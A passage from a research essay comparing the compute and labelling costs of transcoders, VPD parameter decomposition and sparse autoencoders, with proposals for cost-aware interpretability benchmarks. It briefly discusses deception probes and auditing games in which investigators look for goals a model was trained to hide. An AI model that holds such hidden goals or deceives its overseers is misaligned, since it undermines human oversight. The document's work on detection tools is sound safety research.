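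This may be too pessimistic, since experts can overlap in what they do. A lab could also train a small transcoder for each expert and run it only on tokens routed to that expert. Each token would then use nine of the 385 transcoders, which would cut the PLT estimate to about $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, or 1% of pretraining. But a concept handled by 20 experts would appear as 20 features.

The fixed-token assumption becomes hard to justify for parameter decomposition. Each expert receives one in 48 tokens on average, so a run with 13 billion tokens would give each expert only about 270 million. Giving every expert 13 billion, the number used in the published run, would take over 600 billion tokens. The subcomponents would have to cover all the experts' matrices, which would take more than 4 trillion parameters. Masking could also change which experts the router picks in later layers, and I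 expect those sudden switches would make training noisier.

Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Kimi K2 reads the residual stream after the experts' outputs have been added together, so it did not need to reproduce the experts' computation. The work therefore doesn't show whether a full production model can be decomposed with a practical amount of compute.

### Keeping up with model updates

Companies update their models often, and a decomposition describes only one set of weights. Retraining the hypothetical CLT from scratch every month would take about $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs a year, or 0.4% of $10^{26}$. Relabelling 7.9 million features every month with the larger labelling model would cost about $1.8 million a year, so the labels are the part most worth carrying over from one version of the model to the next.

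Starting from the previous version helps with both. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning the base models' autoencoders on real user prompts with responses that Gemma had generated. This was faster than training new ones and let them compare features before and after chat tuning. They cite earlier Google DeepMind work in which most features carried over from the base model to the chat model. They don't report how much compute this saved, and someone would still have to check that an old label fits after fine-tuning has changed what a feature responds to.

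A lab that only wants to know what an update changed can use Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters. With 8,192 features per layer and 380 million tokens, adapters for the hypothetical 37-billion-parameter model would take about $4.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 2% of the compute for a new PLT set. Hu and colleagues' full recipe would take several times more. After a new pretraining run, the lab would have to start the decomposition again, because there is no reason to expect the new model's features to match the old ones.

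Reuse might, in principle, work better for parameter decomposition. If fine-tuning changes only a few subcomponents, the new weights are still a sum of known parts. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, tried fine-tuning VPD's small target model through its subcomponents. Results improved when it trained only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else. This is one informal experiment, and it does not show whether the old causal importance function still works on the altered model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so *SVD and VPD* proposes decomposing only the difference between two checkpoints, which the VPD paper lists as future work.

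### Whether it is worth paying for

VPD's developers consider parameter decomposition more or less ready for larger models of practical interest, partly because it covers attention. They also report less feature splitting, where a wider dictionary breaks one concept into ever finer features. Splitting makes it hard to set a compute budget, because if it never stops, no number of features is clearly enough. If a method settles on a stable number of parts, the lab knows when to stop adding more. People can also edit the parts, because they are the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that a single subcomponent writes, aiming to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces without affecting other text.

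Lee Sharkey, one of VPD's developers, is more cautious in a paper with Vigouroux. They write that scaling parameter decomposition to large models takes "vast compute" and is risky, and they offer their targeted method as the alternative. The two views are compatible if "ready" means that the method no longer needs a conceptual breakthrough. But the evidence for readiness comes from a four-layer model, and it is uncertain how much tuning and how many tokens a larger model would need.

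Ameisen and colleagues defend the up-front compute that CLTs require by arguing that a lab spends it once and then uses the result for many investigations. They found that CLTs improved their graphs enough to justify it. They also say that PLTs, or even raw neurons, can produce useful insights, and they expect better methods to replace CLTs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been more sceptical. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after linear probes had outperformed them at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues call comprehensive sets of autoencoders costly compared with probing and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They say they are more excited about using existing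 autoencoders on real tasks than about inventing new kinds. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare autoencoders with simple baselines.

Probes need far less compute than transcoders. A probe on one layer of the hypothetical model is a list of 7,168 numbers and takes about 14,000 FLOPs per token, while reading every transcoder feature takes 113 billion. But a probe for deception needs examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer worried about hidden goals may not have any. Probes also can't show how one internal step leads to the next. The results that led Google DeepMind to change its priorities were about detection, so they are little evidence on whether attribution graphs are worth the compute.

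Decomposing a single layer is a reasonable compromise. For the hypothetical model, harvesting activations would take around 480 H100-hours and training the transcoder about 19 more at 50% utilisation, for a total of about $1,500. Goodfire did something similar with its autoencoder for Kimi K2, then turned features up and down to steer the model's written reasoning as it was generated. A single-layer transcoder can't trace a computation from prompt to answer, but a lab could use it to check whether the features of its own model are useful before committing hundreds of GPUs to the other layers.

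The price of chips shouldn't decide whether a frontier lab decomposes a production model, at least with transcoders. At $3 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, $10^{26}$ FLOPs of pretraining cost about $170 million, and the CLT costs $54,000. Five engineers at an illustrative $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million for a year. Building the training code, checking the features and reading the graphs could easily take them that long, and they could spend that time on probes instead.

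## Including cost in benchmark comparisons

A lab choosing between these methods wants to know how good a decomposition each can produce with a given amount of compute. Many published comparisons don't measure this, because they hold the number of features or the L0 equal and let the compute vary. Which method performs best can depend on which of these quantities is held equal.

### What to hold equal

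The example here is a CLT with 10 million features on a model with 17 MLP layers, like the largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model. By the parameter formulas, it has five times as many parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. The table gives estimates of how many features the PLTs could have under different rules, with a 60-layer model for comparison.

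| What the comparison holds equal | PLT features, 17 layers | PLT features, 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 10 million | 10 million |
| Training FLOPs, if tokens rise in proportion to features | 22 million | 40 million |
| Parameters, or training FLOPs on the same tokens | 50 million | 158 million |

These estimates assume dense arithmetic. Sparse kernels would bring the FLOP-matched PLTs back to roughly 10 million features.

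PLTs that lose a comparison with 10 million features might win it with 50 million. Equal budgets also allow PLTs far more features on a deeper model, so a tie on a 17-layer model is weak evidence that there would be a tie on a 60-layer model.

Transcoders trained with equal compute can also differ in how much money and compute they need after training. At the higher labelling prices used earlier, labelling the 22 million PLT features would cost about $420,000, compared with $190,000 for the CLT. Reading every PLT feature on live traffic would take more than twice as much compute as reading every CLT feature.

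### CLTs and PLTs at a fixed training cost

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs at a fixed amount of training compute. CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels, which would have helped CLTs more. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires.

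Their main evaluations instead give both designs the same number of features, which favours the CLT. CLTs beat PLTs on every metric of the dictionaries themselves, including reconstruction error and automated interpretability scores. For attribution graphs, the size of the CLT's advantage depends heavily on the metric. The figures below come from example graphs with 10 million features in each design, with the path lengths taken from one prompt and the two scores from another.

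| Metric | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures how much of the direct influence on each node comes from features or input tokens instead of reconstruction errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths that run from the input to the output, not paths that start at an error.

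Most of the gap in replacement scores may come from path length. If about 80% of the influence at each step comes from something other than an error, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of it. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both are close to the reported scores. The check is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that a benchmark shouldn't count shorter paths and higher replacement scores as two independent advantages.

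Other comparisons show smaller gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found a modest advantage for CLTs on GPT-2 when parameter counts were equal. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that the two designs performed very similarly when they replaced the MLP layers of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image model. The CLT was level or slightly better when it replaced only the outputs for the classification token, and about level when it replaced the outputs for all tokens. A 12-layer CLT has an estimated 3.75 times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features, so the PLTs would achieve more accuracy per unit of compute. The study still continued with CLTs because their decoders show directly what each layer contributes to later ones. That is a reasonable choice, but a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not capture this benefit.

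### When a low L0 hides skipped steps

Equal L0 is a poor basis for comparing CLTs and PLTs, because a CLT feature can write to many layers and still count once. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post about a one-week research project, argues that counting features this way rewards CLTs for skipping steps that the target model performs.

The demonstration uses a tiny network with weights set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The CLT has an excellent L0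 score, but the real network can't compute the answer if its second-layer neuron is deleted.

The post also reports that in a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in PLTs trained the same way, active features were spread fairly evenly across layers. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs all layers contributed about equally. The Gemma comparison is less well controlled because different groups trained the two transcoders. Neither test shows that the CLT graphs are wrong, since the true circuits are unknown.

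Ameisen and colleagues describe a milder case themselves. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. The PLT graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not. If the target model really works this way, the CLT graph is faster to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

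Penalizing each extra decoder may not solve the problem. One commenter on the post trained CLTs for Qwen3 with a sparsity penalty that added up each layer's decoder norms separately, and saw little difference in how L0 was spread across layers. For now, a benchmark should report L0 by layer, count active parameters as well as active features, and test whether deleting features changes the target model's behavior as the graph predicts.

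### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with PLTs and CLTs on their 67-million-parameter model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The transcoders had 4,096 or 32,768 features and between 8 and 64 active per layer on average.

The three measures of sparsity can differ widely for the same decomposition. The table gives an example with 16 active units per module, where a module is one transcoder layer or one weight matrix. The parameter counts are estimates based on the model's dimensions.

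| | PLTs | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units per reconstructed MLP output | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Active parameters, four MLP layers | 98,000 | 172,000 | 492,000 |

The CLT averages 40 units per MLP output because later layers receive contributions from all the earlier ones. VPD has 32 because each MLP layer has two matrices. A VPD subcomponent in these layers also has 2.5 times as many parameters as a PLT feature, so at the same nominal L0, VPD uses five times as many parameters as the PLT.

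Under the usual training objectives, VPD did better on all three measures. It raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. However, the test favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained only to reproduce MLP outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained more transcoders on the final output, and VPD's overall advantage disappeared. These transcoders came in three versions. In the clean-input version, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the error-propagating version, each transcoder receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the single-layer version, a transcoder replaces only one MLP layer at a time.

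The transcoders did well only when the test matched their training. The table shows the increase in loss, so lower is better. The ranges cover different numbers of active features, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test | Single-layer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs, clean-input training | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 | – |
| PLTs, error-propagating training | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 | – |
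| PLTs, single-layer training | – | – | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The PLTs from single-layer training were the most robust transcoders, but inserting all four at once still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. CLTs failed in the same way when training and testing differed. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders partly learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the MLP layers. VPD's results are probably stable because its masks expose it to many different partial deletions during training.

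Either method could have ranked first in a benchmark with only one test. The clean-input PLTs are the better choice for closely matching the model's predictions in one fixed set-up. For editing or deleting parts in unplanned combinations, VPD's stability matters more than the lowest loss on a single test.

In a test of interpretability, where a language model had to spot the odd example out, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features trained to reproduce MLP outputs, once very small causal importances were ignored. They scored better than features trained on the final output. So the transcoders that matched VPD's loss were harder to interpret than VPD, while the equally interpretable ones had a higher loss. However, the PLTs trained to reproduce MLP outputs were much more consistent between random seeds than VPD. Their features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with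 the closest match in another run, compared with about 0.5 for VPD's reading and writing directions.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar conflict between metrics when they fine-tuned PLTs with skip connections on GPT-2's final output. The extra compute improved the divergence from GPT-2's predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but slightly worsened the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. For Hu and colleagues, training on the final output and related losses roughly tripled the compute.

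### The difference in budgets

VPD also trained on 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders (13.1 billion compared with 500 million). The next table gives the estimated cost of each method, assuming that the dictionary sizes are per layer, that the transcoders learn only to reproduce MLP outputs, and that all runs reach 20 to 50% of an H100's rated peak. The estimates use the earlier illustrative prices of $3 per GPU-hour and, for labels, $19,000 per million units with a large model or $750 with a small one.

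| | PLTs, 4,096 features | PLTs, 32,768 features | CLT, 32,768 features | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| VPD's FLOPs as a multiple | 590 | 125 | 75 | 1 |
| FLOPs per token to read all units | 25 million | 200 million | 200 million | 1.1 billion |
| Units to label | 16,000 | 131,000 | 131,000 | 10,000 |
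| Training cost | under $5 | under $5 | under $5 | $150 to $360 |
| Labels, large model | $310 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $190 |
| Labels, small model | $12 | $98 | $98 | $8 |

VPD took roughly a hundred times as much training compute as each of the wider transcoders. Training transcoders with every combination of two dictionary sizes, four sparsity levels and both designs would take 16 runs, which together would use only about a tenth of the VPD run's compute.

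Little of the gap in compute between VPD and transcoders arises because VPD also decomposes the attention matrices. If VPD decomposed only the MLP matrices and kept the rest of its design, it would still take an estimated 92% as many FLOPs per token, because the large causal importance function and the repeated passes through the model would remain. The attention parts are better seen as an additional output that takes little extra compute and that these transcoders couldn't provide with any amount of compute.

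The gap also doesn't show that VPD's good results came from its larger budget. The transcoders with 32,768 features had about 3,800 training tokens per feature, several times as many as the large published CLTs, so they were not obviously undertrained. More compute could have gone into adding features, but that doesn't always improve the decomposition. 57% of the features in the smaller PLTs had more than one close match in the larger dictionary, which suggests that much of the extra capacity went into splitting features already found.

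VPD responded differently to extra capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the total number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. (The 10,000 in the table comes from a less strict count.) The small changes are a good sign for stability, but they also mean that the sweep shows little about how VPD improves with compute. Measuring that would require varying the number of training steps.

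An equal-compute test would be affordable. The compute used for VPD would be enough to train PLTs with an estimated 170,000 features per layer on 13.1 billion tokens. One such run would cost a few hundred dollars before tuning. If these larger PLTs still performed worse than VPD under the usual objectives, the original result would be much more convincing.

The ranking changes again if every latent and subcomponent needs a label. With the large labelling model, the small PLTs would be cheapest to train and label, at about $310, followed by VPD at $340 to $550 and the wider transcoders at $2,500. With the small labelling model, training makes up more of the total, and VPD becomes the most expensive option. None of these totals includes tuning, which would probably add more to VPD's cost than to the transcoders'.

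### Pretraining compute recovered

A rise in loss of 0.2 is hard for most people to interpret, and its importance varies between models. The metric "pretraining compute recovered" expresses the loss as a share of the target model's training compute. To calculate it, researchers replace parts of the model with the decomposition, measure the loss, and find the point in the original training run when the model had the same loss. A score of 10% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the target model did after using a tenth of its training compute.

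Bushnaq and colleagues report these results for VPD, leaving out the Δ-components. The target model's own loss is 2.71.

| What the decomposed model keeps | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

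They give the range as 8% to 27%. The only other figure they know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4. They consider the comparison favourable because VPD decomposed every layer of its target model.

The 27% comes from a test that leaves every unimportant subcomponent partly on, at half strength on average, so it is not really a score for a sparse model. Because a sparse autoencoder uses only its active features, the closest equivalents for VPD are the results between 8% and 12%. Those are about the same as the GPT-4 figure, and the models are too different for a small gap in either direction to mean much.

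The metric also depends on how long the target model was trained. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small increase in loss can equal the progress made over a large share of a long training run. In this case, an increase of 0.01 lowers the metric by almost 18 percentage points. The target model was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 under a common rule for compute-efficient training. This probably makes VPD's percentages lower than they would be on a more typical model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparisons between models assume a similar level of training efficiency.

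The learning rate schedule affects the score in the opposite direction. The target's learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, and a model usually improves as the rate falls. An early checkpoint is therefore worse than a model that completed a full, shorter schedule with the same compute, and its loss is easier to match.

Compute recovered does not include the compute used for the decomposition. VPD's sparse model scores 11.8%, which means it performs like a checkpoint that took an estimated $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to reach, but producing the decomposition took over 30 times as many. The aim of VPD is to understand the model rather than to train another one, so this is not an objection to the method. But a table that gives only compute recovered could make a compute-intensive method look efficient.

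Pretraining compute recovered is still worth reporting alongside the raw loss when methods are compared on the same target model, because each method is then measured against the same training curve. Interpreting it across different models requires the raw loss and the training details.

### A reporting procedure

A useful comparison needs enough detail for readers to work out costs under their own assumptions. The following procedure would provide it:

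1. Use the same target model and text for every method, and list which layers and matrices each one covers. Give a separate score for the parts they have in common.
2. Train each method with at least three budgets, each about four times the last, and plot quality against training FLOPs. Include reconstruction error, the change in the model's predictions and at least one test of interpretability.
3. Give L0 per layer and for the whole model, along with the number of active parameters.
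4. Test each method in at least one set-up that differs from its training, such as replacing all layers after training on one at a time.
5. Report the compute for collecting activations, tuning and the final run separately, and include failed runs.
6. Report the cost of reading features on a token, building a graph and labelling a unit.
7. Name the chips and give their number, the hours they ran, the numerical precision and whether the code used sparse kernels.

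A reader can then estimate the total cost in dollars for a particular use:

$$C = C_{\text{activations}} + C_{\text{tuning}} + C_{\text{training}} + T\,c_{\text{read}} + G\,c_{\text{graph}} + N\,c_{\text{label}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens to monitor, $G$ the number of graphs and $N$ the number of units to label. Each $c$ is the compute needed to monitor one token, produce one graph or label one unit. A researcher who studies 50 prompts and a company that monitors billions of tokens could reasonably choose different methods based on the same published figures.

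Existing papers do parts of this well. Draye and colleagues put the tokens, hardware, training time, final L0 and explained variance of both their CLTs in one table. Hu and colleagues give the formula for each FLOP estimate, so a reader can change the number of tokens or features and recalculate. Shabalin and Piotrowski account for their sweeps as well as their final runs. Combining these three practices would meet most of the list and add perhaps a page to a paper.

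A benchmark is more informative if it compares methods at several compute budgets. A result at one budget can't show whether a method is still improving with more compute, and the ranking of two methods may change with the budget. With three budgets, each four times the last, the two smaller runs add less than a third to the compute of the largest.

Benchmark reports are most likely to mislead by accident in how they count tuning. A TopK transcoder lets a researcher set L0 directly, whereas VPD could easily need the seven-run search estimated earlier. If it does, a paper that reports only the best run of each method understates VPD's compute by a factor of seven, while its figure for the transcoder may be nearly right. One solution is to give every method the same tuning budget and plot the best result against the total compute used so far. Experience from earlier projects also reduces the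 number of trial runs, so papers should report where their starting settings came from.

Every plot should also include the target model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B until they added the linear map that corrects the output. Based on the model's width, the map has an estimated 4% as many parameters as a transcoder with 32,768 features. Training the map involves running the whole model, so the plot should include that compute too.

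Neurons matched or beat transcoders on a standard set of classification tasks for all eight models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, but transcoders did better in some other comparisons. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active features per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than TopK transcoders. Even on specific two-word phrases, where transcoders have their clearest advantage, the best neurons got a classification score of 0.988 out of 1, so a benchmark that used only this score would not have shown the difference.

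### Whether equal budgets are fair to new methods

Developers of a new method could object that equal compute budgets favour mature methods. Transcoders have had years of work on kernels, initialisation and default settings. VPD appeared in 2026, and its developers describe the adversary's search procedure as relatively primitive. With the compute that the wider PLTs used, VPD could run for only about 3,200 of its 400,000 steps. That would almost certainly produce a poor decomposition, and it would not show what VPD might achieve with better engineering.

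Comparing methods at a single compute budget can mislead decisions about which research to fund, because a method that improves steadily with compute may be more promising than one that is ahead today but has stopped improving. Plotting results at several budgets solves much of this problem by showing the trend as well as the current ranking. Reporting FLOPs alongside GPU-hours helps distinguish a method that needs a lot of arithmetic from one whose code leaves the chips idle.

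Developers could add a second curve for savings they expect but haven't achieved, and explain why they expect them. This curve should stay separate because expected savings may not materialize. For example, anyone who had assumed in advance that sparse kernels would cut the cost of CLTs in proportion to the FLOPs saved would have greatly underestimated the bill.

A lab that needs a tool this year has to pay for an immature method's failed runs and slow code, whether or not the method itself is the cause. Making allowances for new methods in a benchmark would only hide that expense from the lab.

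An immature method can also win when compute is equal, and such a win deserves extra weight. In the fixed-compute comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, for example, the CLTs were competitive without sparse kernels.

### Adding cost to existing benchmarks

Shared benchmarks would be a natural place to apply these rules. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders with one another, so it can't be used to choose between families of methods. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, has two tracks. One tests how well methods find the parts of a model that matter for a task, and the other tests how well they locate a particular variable in the model's computation. Each track has a public leaderboard that scores submissions on a private test set.

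*MIB* sets common standards for models, datasets and metrics, and could also set one for compute. The organisers of such a leaderboard could count each submission's parameters and measure its time per token on fixed hardware, but they would have to rely on the developers to report the compute used for training and tuning. Even rough figures would help, because compute can differ a hundredfold between methods, so a 50% reporting error would hardly matter.

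A leaderboard shouldn't combine quality and compute into one score, because users differ in how much compute they would trade for quality. It could instead mark the submissions that no other entry beats on both. The leaderboard could then highlight a method that uses little compute and has modest accuracy alongside one that uses more and gets better results. Comparing them with the neuron baseline would show how much either method adds.

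A more realistic test would fix the whole budget, including people's time. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a benchmark based on auditing games, in which investigators try to discover a fact or goal that a model has been trained to hide. Organisers could give each team the same money and number of days, and let it decide how much to spend on training, labels and reading graphs. One team might train a large CLT, while another might use probes and spend the rest on researchers. Each team would be scored on how often it found the hidden fact or goal.

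Such a test would be expensive. The results would depend partly on the investigators' skill, so organisers would need several teams for each method, as well as models with different kinds of secrets. The test would also measure only one use of a decomposition, so a method that does worse in an auditing game could still be the better choice for editing a model's weights.
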